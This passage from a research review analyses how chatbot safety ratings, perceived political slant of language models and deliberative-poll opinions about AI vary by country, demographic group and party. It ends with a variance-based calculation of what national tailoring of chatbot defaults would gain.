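| Who judged each conversation | 60 to 70 of the raters | All 104 |
| Main purpose | Comparing locations | Comparing age, gender and ethnic groups |

Raters answered between 16 and 24 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering topics such as hatred, misinformation and political bias. Homan and colleagues combine both parts in their analysis and count a reply as unsafe if the rater gave an "unsafe" answer to any of them. A rater who objects only to a political remark therefore counts the same as one who sees a danger to someone's life.

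Homan and colleagues tested race, gender, age and education, but not country. When they analyzed each trait separately, South Asian raters were clearly more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe. Most of the raters in India were presumably South Asian, so the difference may be between countries, ethnic groups, or both.

Age had the clearest effect of any single trait. Younger raters called more conversations unsafe, and Homan and colleagues put the probability that this effect is large at 94%. Other effects appeared only when the researchers combined traits. Among White and South Asian raters, women reported more safety problems than men, but among East Asian raters they reported fewer. Analyzing gender alone would average these opposite effects and show little difference between men and women.

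Sensitivity to harm also differed between groups. As conversations went from benign to extremely harmful, the estimated chance that an Indigenous rater would call them unsafe rose by 33 points, from 20% to 53%. For White raters, it rose by only 11 points. But there were only 10 Indigenous raters, so a few unusual people could have strongly influenced the estimate for that group.

The four traits and the phase of data collection together explained 28% of the variance on the latent scale, or 30% when the model included combinations of traits. These figures overstate the importance of traits because the phases used different conversations, and those in the last phase were more often unsafe. A better test is whether people with the same traits are similarly strict. Accounting for traits and their combinations reduced the variance in strictness between raters by only about 8%, and the estimates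 are uncertain enough that the true reduction could be zero. When the model treated each trait separately, the variance didn't fall at all.

### Region and moral values in judgments of offensiveness

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) covered more of the world but studied social media comments instead of chatbot replies. Its 4,309 participants, from 21 countries in eight regions, gave the offensiveness ratings that Prabhakaran and colleagues used for their Group Association Index. Each person rated 40 of 4,554 comments on a five-point scale, and at least three people from every region rated each comment. As in OpenAI's study, all participants could read English, which may hide differences between countries.

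Participants also answered 36 questions about moral values, such as loyalty, equality and respect for authority. Davani and colleagues used these answers to sort people into six groups with similar values, wherever they lived. This let them compare agreement among people from the same region with agreement among people who shared similar values.

| | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else |
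|---|---|---|
| Eight regions | 0.09 to 0.14 | 0.09 to 0.11 |
| Six moral groups | 0.07 to 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.12 |

Agreement was low everywhere, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.

Members of the most united moral group agreed with each other more than people in any region did. But members of the group with the lowest scores on most moral values agreed with each other less (0.07) than with outsiders (0.10). In three of the eight regions, but only one of the six moral groups, members agreed with each other significantly more than with outsiders after correction for the number of tests. Davani and colleagues conclude that regions generally have more distinct perspectives than moral groups.

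Region and values can't be cleanly compared because they are related. One moral group consisted mostly of people from the Indian, Arab and sub-Saharan African regions. Davani and colleagues didn't test how well region alone, values alone and both together predict ratings, so their results don't show how much either adds to the other.

Regions disagreed most about comments that mention a social group, such as Muslims or transgender people. One comment complained about transgender athletes and blamed feminism. Most raters in the Arab region, Latin America, North America and Oceania found it offensive, while most raters in the other four regions didn't. The researchers chose many of the comments because earlier raters had disagreed about them, so people would probably agree more about ordinary comments.

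### Why group averages predict individuals badly

Treating a group's average as a description of its members is called the ecological fallacy. In the conversation about the lynching tree, Black raters were about twice as likely as White raters to call the chatbot's reply unsafe. If you guessed "unsafe" for every Black rater and "not unsafe" for every White rater, you would still be wrong about 16 of the 48 people, or 33%, compared with 48% if you guessed "unsafe" for everyone.

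Group averages can even suggest the opposite of what holds for individuals. In Flanders and Nungsari's study, religious countries were the most positive about AI, but the least positive group of individuals was also religious.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested whether demographic traits help predict individual judgments of toxic content. They added components for demographic groups to a model that learns each rater's habits from that person's own ratings, but this didn't significantly improve the predictions.

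However, the original model already used each rater's past ratings. If older people are stricter, it could learn from those ratings that a particular older person is strict, without data on age. The result shows that traits add little to predictions based on a person's past ratings, but they might still help predict a new rater's ratings.

In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski and co-authors tested this more directly by training language models to predict individual ratings from people's gender, age, race and education. Including these traits still didn't significantly improve predictions, while training on a person's own ratings improved them by a relatively large margin. The study didn't include nationality, religion or political views, so it doesn't show that every trait is uninformative.

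The group differences in the safety data are compatible with these weak predictions, because tens of thousands of ratings are enough to detect small differences between averages.

### When country predicts better than traits

Country predicts people's answers best on questions that people in a country debate together, such as gay rights or climate policy, and when researchers know only basic facts like age and gender. It predicts answers about basic values less well, and its advantage shrinks when researchers also know people's attitudes.

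Country and all 15 traits together left between 57% and 72% of the variance in Europeans' alignment scores unexplained. The unexplained share would probably be larger for single answers. If answers to 40 questions were independent within each country, and countries differed in the same direction on every question, country differences that explained only 0.6% of the variance in each answer would explain 20% of the variance in the average score. Real answers are correlated, so country may explain more than 0.6% of the variance for a typical question, but the share could still be far below 20%.

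Some of the unexplained variance is noise, and the rest comes from lasting differences between people who live in the same country and share the same recorded traits, such as age, education and religion.

None of these studies compares how well country and personal traits predict which chatbot reply people choose. PRISM's regression used only features of the replies, so it can't make this comparison. The five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues would be a good dataset to start with, because its samples are representative and thousands of people judged the same replies. Researchers could predict each person's choices from country, from traits and from both, then add a few of the person's earlier choices to see how much the predictions improve.

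## Partisan disagreement in the United States about chatbot political bias

Wightman and colleagues didn't include political party among the 15 traits they compared with country, although party divides Americans deeply. In the largest study of partisan views on chatbot bias, Republicans and Democrats mostly agreed that language models lean left, and both gave higher ratings to answers that didn't lean either way. This agreement is surprising, since Americans asking about politics should be among the people most likely to want opposite things from a chatbot.

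Republicans and Democrats in the United States disagree about how chatbots should respond by default. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" in systems that federal agencies buy. The order called for "neutral, nonpartisan tools", as quoted in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). Trump and other conservatives had accused chatbots of bias against them, while Democrats feared that the order would tilt AI to the right. Setting a different default for each country wouldn't settle this disagreement, because Republicans and Democrats would still share the American one.

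### How Americans rated the slant of chatbot answers

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies. They then had 10,007 Americans compare the answers head to head without knowing which model wrote which (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Participants judged whether each answer was slanted and in which direction. The researchers averaged the 180,126 judgments, about 18 per person, to score each model.

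One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. Participants thought an answer from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba was left-leaning, since it favored abolition and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. They thought an answer from Google's Gemini was neutral and one from Amazon's Nova was fairly right-leaning.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Republican and Democratic participants both saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats saw one in the models of seven, but Republicans thought the slant was stronger. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. The averages for Google and DeepSeek were not statistically distinguishable from neutral, so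 some of the perceived slants must have been slight.

The researchers repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Americans rated every major model except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning. They rated Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the most left-leaning, even though Musk had promised to make it politically neutral. Democrats saw less slant than Republicans did but still saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models.

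Even when Republicans and Democrats both tend to see a chatbot's answer as leaning the same way, most of the disagreement can be within each party. Suppose 70% of Republicans and 55% of Democrats call an answer left-leaning. If the parties are equally large, the difference between them accounts for only 2.4% of the variance in their answers. The real figure could be higher or lower, and researchers could calculate it from the study's public data.

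The agreement may not extend to questions of fact. Westwood and colleagues mostly chose topics that require weighing one value against another, such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship. If a chatbot contradicts a belief common in one party, people who hold it may call the answer biased even when it is correct. Hall and his co-authors plan to test questions with clear factual answers.

### What partisans want from an answer

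A Democrat who thinks a chatbot leans left may be happy with it, so beliefs about bias don't show what people want. Westwood and colleagues also asked participants to rate the quality of the answers. Republicans and Democrats each rated answers that leaned toward their own side higher than the other party did. But Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave much higher ratings to answers without a slant.

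People may call an answer neutral because they agree with it. Suppose a Republican gives 80 points to an answer that defends the death penalty and calls it neutral, while a Democrat does the same for an answer that opposes it. Both appear to prefer neutral answers, but they want opposite ones. Agreement can't fully explain which answers people call neutral, though, because many Democrats recognized left-leaning answers as left-leaning.

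Better evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers instructed the models to be neutral. Participants saw less slant in the resulting answers, and the change was largest among Republicans. Participants also rated these answers higher and were more willing to use the models that produced them. The neutral answers contained more words such as "balance" and "complex". The answer from Google's model on the death penalty gave strong arguments for each side and included a statement that states remain divided.

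If people in both parties really do prefer neutral answers, the measured split between them depends on whether a neutral answer is available. Suppose people can choose only between a left-leaning and a right-leaning reply, and 80% in each party choose the one from their own side. The between-party share is then 36%. Now add a neutral reply that 70% of people in each party choose, while the other 30% divide as before:

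| | Right-leaning reply | Neutral reply | Left-leaning reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 24% | 70% | 6% |
| Democrats | 6% | 70% | 24% |

The between-party share falls to 3.5%, although people's politics have not changed. A developer who saw only the first result might build separate Republican and Democratic chatbots, when a single neutral default would suit most people in both parties.

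Neutrality has drawbacks, though. In February 2024, Gemini wouldn't say whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more, and Google quickly fixed the problem. Hall thinks a chatbot should lay out the main perspectives when a question depends on competing values, but state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. He also warns that a neutral answer can favor the status quo. People who want change may therefore see neutral answers as slanted.

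### How developers test for bias

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all describe neutrality as their goal, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*. But they don't all mean the same thing by it. *LLM Civic Discourse Convening Topic Primer* contrasts Anthropic's aim of "political even handedness" with OpenAI's focus on "objectivity". A chatbot can be even-handed without being objective, for example by writing an equally persuasive essay for whichever side a user picks.

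Anthropic and OpenAI have both published tests in which an AI model scores a chatbot's answers to political prompts, which makes the tests easy to repeat. Hall objects that the companies use their own models as judges, and that a politically biased model may not be able to detect its own bias. He and his co-authors also found that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of real Americans. He argues that even if the ratings matched, the public would have little reason to trust a company that grades itself.

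In June 2026, The Washington Post gave political questions to several chatbots and checked which side's arguments the answers contained. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides' arguments in 93%. OpenAI and Google were also at opposite ends in the first round of ratings by Westwood and colleagues. DeepSeek was close to neutral in those ratings but not in the Post's test, perhaps because the model and the questions were different. The Post analyzed the content of the answers, so its results don't show whether Republicans and Democrats would perceive those answers differently.

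### What national polls add

Most Americans have little experience of asking chatbots about politics. In an October 2026 Pew survey, only 8% of adults were using chatbots for information about that year's elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). In a Gallup poll from May, 7% relied on AI a great deal or a fair amount for news (Semafor, 2026, *Americans aren't using AI for news, poll finds*). Many people polled about chatbot bias will therefore answer from what they have heard about AI rather than from replies they have read.

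Polls show widespread doubt about whether AI is neutral. In June 2025, 39% of Americans said generative AI is not a neutral tool, 35% said it is and 26% were unsure, according to Verasight's *Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral*. A year later, 57% of voters had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events, according to Beecher Local's *Poll* (2026). But the first question was about built-in assumptions of any kind, the second combined accuracy with bias, and neither was about which way AI leans. Pollsters do not seem to have asked this nationally and published the answers by party, so the study by Westwood and colleagues remains the main evidence on which way people think AI leans.

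It is also hard to tell from polls whether Republicans and Democrats disagree about chatbots giving political opinions. The closest poll question is about voting advice. In March 2026, 59% of Republicans, 63% of Democrats and 67% of independents were not comfortable using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate, according to Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026). With 1,000 respondents in total, the four-point gap between the parties could easily be due to chance. Age made a much bigger difference, with 48% of people aged 30 to 49 comfortable, compared with 22% of those 65 and older. However, someone who wouldn't use a chatbot to help choose a candidate might still want its opinion on a tax proposal.

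Members of both parties worry more about too little government regulation of chatbots than too much, according to Pew Research Center's *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*.

### Party gaps compared with country gaps

Some questions about AI make it possible to compare disagreement between parties with disagreement between countries. The table below treats each pair of political groups as two countries of equal size, and compares the share of disagreement that lies between them with the share that lies between Pew's 25 countries.

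| Answer | Political groups | Share between these groups | Share between 25 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Republicans 50%, Democrats 51% | 0.01% | 4.0% |
| Has heard a lot about AI | Republicans 39%, Democrats 52% | 1.7% | 7.3% |
| Trusts own country to regulate AI | Republicans 54%, Democrats 36% | 3.3% | 8.5% |
| Trusts the US to regulate AI | Australian right 53%, Australian left 15% | 16% | 9.5% |

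The figures on concern come from a Pew survey summarized in *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). The Next Web, a technology news site, reports the American figures on trust. The comparison on awareness is looser than the others because the figures from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* combine the top two of five answers, while "a lot" was a single answer in Pew's survey.

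On all three American questions, the parties differ less than the countries do. To match the 8.5% share for trust in one's own country, Republicans and Democrats would have to be about 29 points apart instead of 18. In Australia, the gap between left and right produces a larger share than the differences between 25 countries, but that figure leaves out Australians in the political center. If half of Australians were in the center and their trust were midway between that of the left and the right, the share would fall to 8%, slightly below the share for countries.

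These comparisons between parties and countries have weaknesses. People choose a party partly because of their opinions, but few choose their nationality that way. The countries also differ widely, with Japan and Nigeria both included, and the parties might look further apart than the countries if the comparison used 25 countries that were more alike.

Party gaps can also change quickly. Republicans had been more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI since 2021, but the difference had almost disappeared by Pew's latest survey. According to Axios (2026), OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, after the presidency had changed parties. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that in February 2026 Democrats were more skeptical than Republicans of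 the government's ability to regulate AI, which it presents as a change. Some of these gaps may reflect who is president more than what people want from AI.

The biggest limitation is that none of these questions asks people to judge a chatbot's reply. If 75% of Republicans and 25% of Democrats wanted a chatbot to defend a particular policy, the between-party share would be 25%, far above every between-country share in the table. To compare parties and countries properly, researchers would have to show the same political replies to people in several countries and record each person's party.

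### Political splits in other countries

Research outside the United States has often tested the models rather than surveyed people about them. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that chatbots' political positions are close to those of Danish parties such as the Social Democrats and The Alternative, and notes similar results from Germany, Norway and the Netherlands. The Danish researchers also created fictional voters based on real candidates' answers to a political questionnaire and asked chatbots which party each should vote for. The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often, and some never put the Conservatives first.

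These three parties are on the left, in the center and on the right, so a survey that asked Danes only whether a chatbot leans left or right could miss the bias. Researchers who repeat the American study in a country with many parties would need to ask respondents which parties an answer favors.

In Japan, Miyazaki and Hall asked five models to recommend parties to simulated voters, collecting 36,300 observations. Changing a voter's policy positions moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing traits such as gender or region moved them by at most 7. The study doesn't show whether supporters of different Japanese parties would see the same answer as biased, or whether they would prefer a neutral one, as Americans seem to.

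## Whether deliberation narrows disagreement

Discussion changes what people want from chatbots, but there is only weak evidence that it brings countries closer together. The best data come from a 2023 forum in which people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States rated proposals for chatbots before and after a weekend of discussion. The countries moved closer on some proposals and further apart on others. On the proposals for which variance within and between countries can be calculated, over 90% of the disagreement was within countries, both before and after the discussion.

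### How a deliberative poll works

The forum used deliberative polling, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the goal is to find out what a representative group of citizens would think about an issue if they had the time and resources to consider it more deeply. A poll usually has five steps:

1. Researchers recruit a group that resembles the population and survey its members.
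2. The members read balanced material with arguments for and against each proposal.
3. They discuss the proposals in small groups and agree on questions for experts.
4. Experts with competing views answer the questions.
5. The researchers survey everyone again.

Ideally, a control group answers both surveys without deliberating in between. Many people change their answers even if they have heard no new arguments, so researchers need to compare the participants' changes with the control group's.

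Meta ran the 2023 forum with the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. YouGov recruited between 336 and 414 participants per country, and 1,108 people in total for the control groups. Participants met by video with others from their own country and spoke that country's language. They considered 38 proposals and rated most of them from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The table shows average ratings before and after the discussions for five proposals.

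| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user isn't informed | 5.08 → 4.02 | 4.14 → 3.23 | 5.04 → 4.34 | 5.11 → 4.15 |
| People should be able to use chatbots in their relationships without the other person knowing | 4.44 → 3.99 | 3.16 → 3.04 | 2.70 → 2.92 | 3.69 → 3.49 |
| Chatbots should be able to give offensive responses if users are informed | 6.13 → 5.61 | 4.86 → 4.72 | 5.41 → 5.35 | 5.31 → 5.50 |
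| Chatbots should be able to use conversational tactics to draw out the deepest feelings of informed users | 6.88 → 7.32 | 5.89 → 5.83 | 5.93 → 6.46 | 6.04 → 5.90 |
| Chatbots should use people's online activity to personalize replies | 7.01 → 6.73 | 4.04 → 3.92 | 5.74 → 5.88 | 5.18 → 5.07 |

Relative to the control groups, participants' support for chatbots using past conversations without telling the user fell by 1.1 points in Brazil, 0.6 in the United States and 0.5 in both Spain and Germany, although the German drop wasn't statistically significant. Across 36 proposals in four countries, 30 of the 144 changes relative to the control groups were significant, while chance alone would produce about seven.

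Sometimes opinion changed much in only one country. The share of people who wanted human-like chatbots rose from 37.7% to 53.7% in Spain, but changed by 4 percentage points or less in the other countries.

### Movement, spread and distance

A discussion can change the overall average, the spread of opinion within each country, and the distance between countries. One can change without another. For example, if every country's average falls by one point, the overall average falls but the distance between countries stays the same.

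The lab published each country's average ratings but not how widely individual ratings varied. For many of the proposals, it also published the percentages of people who were opposed, in the middle or in favor. Scoring these answers as 0, 5 and 10 gives a rough estimate of the variance within and between countries. The calculation below counts each country equally and leaves out people who answered "don't know".

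| Proposal | Overall average | Within-country variance | Between-country variance | Between-country share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using past conversations without informing users | 5.0 → 3.8 | 22.0 → 20.8 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 1.3% → 1.4% |
| Undisclosed use in relationships | 3.3 → 3.1 | 18.6 → 17.9 | 0.71 → 0.30 | 3.7% → 1.7% |
| Offensive responses | 5.9 → 5.8 | 20.4 → 21.3 | 0.27 → 0.10 | 1.3% → 0.4% |
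| Conversational tactics | 6.8 → 7.0 | 18.5 → 17.8 | 0.20 → 0.44 | 1.1% → 2.4% |
| Using online activity | 6.1 → 5.9 | 19.2 → 19.4 | 1.84 → 1.68 | 8.7% → 8.0% |

On offensive responses, the countries came closer together while people within them disagreed slightly more. On conversational tactics, the reverse happened. On chatbots' use of past conversations, the average answer changed a lot but the level of disagreement hardly did. Small changes in the between-country variance may be due to chance, which alone contributes about 0.04. The before and after figures also cover slightly different people, because fewer participants answered "don't know" after the discussions.

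For the 35 proposals that participants rated from 0 to 10, the variance between countries can be calculated from the published average ratings. On average, it fell from 0.24 to 0.19. It fell for 22 proposals and rose for 13. In the control groups, the average variance rose slightly, from 0.15 to 0.17.

Discussion may not be the only reason the participants' countries came closer together. They started much further apart than the control groups' countries and ended up about as far apart as them. Germany is probably one reason for the larger initial gap. Before the discussions, German participants differed significantly from the German control group on 13 of 36 proposals, while no other country had more than three such differences. Groups that start further apart have more room to come together, so the narrowing might have been smaller if more typical Germans had taken part.

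Discussion also widened some gaps between groups within countries and narrowed others. In Brazil, the gap between men and women on whether chatbots should be human-like grew from 7 to 14 percentage points. In Spain, the gap between men and women on whether informed users should be free to have romantic relationships with chatbots shrank from 19 to 12 points. Differences between people who had and hadn't used chatbots generally narrowed.

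### Why the share can rise when disagreement falls

Suppose that before a discussion, the between-country variance is 5 and the within-country variance is 95, so the between-country share of the total is 5 / 100, or 5%. After the discussion, the variances are 4 and 60. Disagreement has fallen both within and between countries, but the between-country share has risen to 4 / 64, or 6.25%.

The share rose because the within-country variance fell by 37% and the between-country variance by only 20%. If researchers published only the two shares, readers might think that the discussion had made the countries disagree more. A falling share can also mislead, since it can mean that people within each country disagree more than before. Researchers should therefore publish both variances along with the share.

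### Answering twice also changes opinions

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 44 questions from the 2023 forum, total variance on the median question fell by 9.3% among participants and by 5.8% in the control groups. Compared question by question, the typical difference between the two groups' changes was only 1.7 percentage points. Most of the narrowing would therefore probably have happened without discussion.

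Most of the narrowing must also have happened within countries. Even on the use of online activity, where countries' averages were furthest apart, differences between countries made up only 8.7% of the total variance before the discussions. Eliminating those differences entirely would have reduced the total variance by less than 9.3%.

An earlier forum, in 2022, had 6,342 participants from 32 countries and dealt with bullying in virtual reality. The total variance on the median question fell by 4.0% among participants and by 6.8% in the control groups. Among participants, it rose on 39% of the questions. So discussion can also leave people more divided than just answering the survey twice would have.

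The control groups also show how inconsistent people's answers are. Goyal and colleagues calculated the correlation between people's first answers and how much they changed them. In the 2023 control groups, it was −0.526 on the median question, because people with extreme answers tended to give more moderate ones the second time. If answers are equally spread in both surveys, a correlation of −m between first answers and changes implies a correlation of 1 − 2m² between first and second answers. Here that is

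1 − 2 × 0.526² ≈ 0.45

Dividing the between-country share by this correlation roughly corrects for noise, as it does with repeated ratings of chatbot replies. This would raise the share for using online activity from 8.7% to about 19%, and the share for using past conversations from 1.3% to about 3%. The corrected shares are probably somewhat too high, because some people in the control groups may really have changed their minds between the surveys.

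### What could make opinions converge

Better information is one possible cause of the convergence. The proportion of participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, for example, rose from 39.5% to 60.0% in Germany and from 25.3% to 32.7% in Brazil. But the lab doesn't report whether the participants who learned most were also the ones whose opinions converged.

Goyal and colleagues looked for causes in the transcripts of a 2021 event at American colleges, where 617 people in 116 groups discussed political, economic and climate reforms. Language models scored 6,232 statements for how much they supported a proposal, from 0 (opposition) to 2 (support), how well speakers justified them and whether they contained new ideas. In groups whose statements were one point more supportive on average, opinions moved 1.6 points further towards the proposal on a scale from 0 to 10.

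This link was stronger in groups that gave more examples or anecdotes. In groups whose average justification score was one point higher (on a scale from 1 to 5), the 1.6 points became about 2.1. New ideas made no clear difference, which suggests people weren't simply learning new facts from each other. But they had already read the main arguments in the briefing material, and some may have changed their minds before the discussion began. The event had no control group, so the result doesn't show that the statements caused the changes.

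Social pressure is harder to rule out. People who said nothing about a proposal also moved in the direction of their group's statements, but they may have been persuaded or just reluctant to disagree. Goyal and colleagues argue that if people were merely conforming, they would all move towards the average, and their order from least to most supportive would stay the same. But discussion changed that order more than answering the survey twice did. In about 66% of pairs of participants from the 2023 forum, the person who was more in favor of a proposal beforehand was still more in favor afterwards, compared with 69% in the control groups.

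But conformity can also change the order of people's ratings when they talk in separate groups. Suppose Anna rates a proposal 6 and her group's average is 3, while Ben rates it 5 and his group's average is 8. If both move most of the way towards their own group's average, Anna might end up at 4 and Ben at 7, even though neither has heard a convincing argument. Researchers could test for this by checking whether ratings within each group became more alike while the groups' averages moved apart.

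Convergence between countries may well come from shared briefing material, since people who read the same arguments may reach similar conclusions. It can't come from people in different countries persuading each other, because Brazilian participants never talked to German ones. The control groups received no briefing material, so comparing them with the participants doesn't separate the effect of reading from that of discussion.

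A 2017 deliberative poll in South Korea on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors was better designed for this purpose. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes how organizers surveyed people before giving them any information, after presentations and study materials, and again after a three-day session. The change between the last two surveys roughly shows the session's effect. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) likewise measured opinions after people had prepared and again after they had talked. The gap between the two most extreme opinions in each group shrank during the discussion, especially when people had prepared by reflecting with an AI. So talking can narrow disagreement within a small group, even after people have considered the issue on their own.

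People dropping out can't explain the changes in the 2023 averages, because the before and after figures come from the same people. But only 39% of those invited took part, while 74% of the control group answered the second survey. Although YouGov weighted both groups, people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may still be unusually open to changing their minds.

### Later forums and related exercises

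Later forums have moved from chatbots to AI agents, which carry out tasks for users. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* of April 2025 reports that participants in an October 2024 forum considered how proactive and personalized agents should be. An unofficial copy of Meta's list, *Community Forums*, lists 887 participants from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

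Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that in November 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part in a joint forum with 503 people in India and the United States. The Collective Intelligence Project developed a round of its Global Dialogues survey alongside the forum, but the survey collects opinions without the kind of discussion held at the forum.

Other exercises measure agreement within one country or across a whole group of participants. At a workshop on AI regulation in Taiwan in December 2024, people agreed more after deliberation on most statements. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) measures agreement as 1 / (1 + standard deviation). The score for the statement that developers must be accountable for harm caused by AI content rose from 0.44 to 0.47, which implies that the variance fell by roughly a fifth.

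In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), support for a policy on AI assistants rose every time people evaluated its clauses one by one. This rise in average support doesn't show whether different groups came closer together.

Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans help draft a constitution for AI, a list of principles for it to follow. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own. This process can show which principles many people already support, but not whether discussion would increase that support.

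In the United Kingdom, Tessler and co-authors (2024) used a language model as a mediator. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political issue, and the model drafted a statement that the whole group might accept. The members criticized the draft, and the model revised it. The groups were less divided afterwards, and participants tended to prefer the model's statements to those written by human mediators. The study didn't compare countries, so it doesn't show whether a mediator could reduce disagreement between them.

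### Whether changes last and spread

The 2023 forum surveyed people only twice, so it doesn't show whether they kept their new opinions. Researchers could find out by surveying participants and control groups again several months later. If the countries' averages had returned to their starting points, the narrowing would be of little use to a developer choosing a long-term default.

Simulating the discussion for everyone who missed it is not yet a reliable alternative. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* tested AI agents based on real people's survey records from the South Korean poll. The agents did not reproduce the panel's starting opinions or how those opinions changed.

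People who don't take part in a forum may also keep their old opinions. After the 2023 forum, Brazilian participants rated using past conversations without informing users at 4.02, while the Brazilian control group rated it at 5.85. The gap between the two groups had grown from 0.7 points before the discussions to 1.8, which was larger than the gap between the participants of any two countries (at most 1.1 points). If a developer followed the Brazilian participants and ruled the practice out, the default would be a better fit for people who had discussed it than for the far larger number who hadn't.

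## Calculating what national tailoring would gain

A developer can set one default for everyone, give each country its own, or fit the chatbot to each user. The variance split puts an upper limit on how much better national or individual tailoring could fit people's preferences than a single default. The actual gain is usually smaller, because developers have to use limited data to estimate what people want.

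### How much disagreement each default leaves

Suppose people differ in how warm they want a chatbot's replies to be, and the developer can choose any level of warmth. A simple measure of how badly a default fits is

loss = average of (t_i − d_i)²

Here t_i is the warmth person i wants and d_i is the warmth they get. The best single default is the average of what everyone wants, and the loss is then the variance of people's stable tastes. If each country gets its own average, only the within-country part of that variance remains. If each user gets exactly what they want, the loss is zero.

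The earlier example of noisy ratings had a country variance of 0.05, a personal variance of 0.35 and a noise variance of 0.60. Noise isn't part of what people want, so it doesn't count as loss. The global default has a loss of 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.40, and national defaults have a loss of 0.35. National tailoring therefore removes 12.5% of the loss, which is the between-country share after correcting for noise.

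This average can hide a large gain for one country. Suppose nine of ten equally large countries have the same average, and the between-country variance is still 0.05. A national default would reduce the loss from 0.80 to 0.35 in the tenth country, but only from 0.356 to 0.35 in the other nine. The developer could make an exception for the tenth country and keep one default for the rest.

### When the choice is yes or no

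Squared distance suits matters of degree, such as warmth or length, where a chatbot can settle in the middle. For yes-or-no choices, such as whether to mention faith, it makes more sense to count how many people get what they want. The best single global default satisfies the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the overall proportion who say yes. The best national defaults satisfy the larger of p_c and 1 − p_c in each country, where p_c is the proportion in country c who say yes.

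| Yes in A and B | Between-country share | Satisfied by one global default | Satisfied by national defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 4% | 50% | 60% |
| 75% and 55% | 4% | 65% | 65% |
| 95% and 55% | 21% | 75% | 75% |
| 80% and 20% | 36% | 50% | 80% |

When 60% of people in country A and 40% in country B say yes, national defaults satisfy 10 more people in 100 than a single shared default would, although the between-country share is only 4%. When the figures are 75% and 55%, the gap and the share are about the same, but national defaults gain nothing because the majority in both countries wants the same response. This is true even when the share is 21%, as long as the majorities agree. In all four rows, a chatbot that followed each user's preference would satisfy everyone.

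### How many ratings a national default needs

A developer doesn't know a country's true average and has to estimate it. With n respondents who each give one rating, the estimate has an expected squared error of (0.35 + 0.60)/n in the example. The loss from national defaults is then

0.35 + 0.95/n

The global average comes from far more people, so its error is negligible and its loss stays at 0.40. National defaults beat the global one only if 0.95/n is less than 0.05, which requires more than 19 respondents per country. In general, the break-even number of respondents per country is (1 − F)/F, where F is the raw between-country share. This number is 9 for a share of 10% and 99 for a share of 1%.

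A survey with 1,000 people per country easily passes this test, but PRISM has too few participants from most of its countries. The break-even number is an average, and a country close to the global average needs many more respondents before its own default is worthwhile, because it has less to gain.

Surveying more people doesn't correct a biased sample. In the example, the typical distance between a country's average and the global average is √0.05, or about 0.22. If an online panel's bias is larger than that, a national default based on the panel will usually be worse than the global default.

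For yes-or-no choices, national defaults based on small samples can do harm. Suppose 55% of people in a country say yes. In about a third of surveys of 19 people, most would say no, and the developer would choose the less popular default. If 75% say yes in the other country, a single global default would almost certainly avoid this mistake.

Kirk and colleagues chose a language model using samples of PRISM's American participants that varied in size and makeup. Smaller samples more often led to a model that Americans liked less on average. Choosing with 100 White participants worked better for the American population as a whole than choosing with a representative sample of 100, but it left non-White Americans worse off. A national default can also leave minorities worse off, because it favors the tastes of the majority.

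In this example, individual tailoring needs only two ratings from a user to do better than a perfectly measured national average. If a user answers the same question m times, the average of their answers has an expected squared error of 0.60/m. The loss is therefore 0.60 with one rating, which is too noisy, and 0.30 with two.

However, this assumes that the noise in the two ratings is independent and that both ratings concern the same question. Two ratings of condolence replies are little help in predicting how someone wants a chatbot to discuss taxes. Every user also has to supply their own ratings, while one survey is enough to set a default for a whole country.

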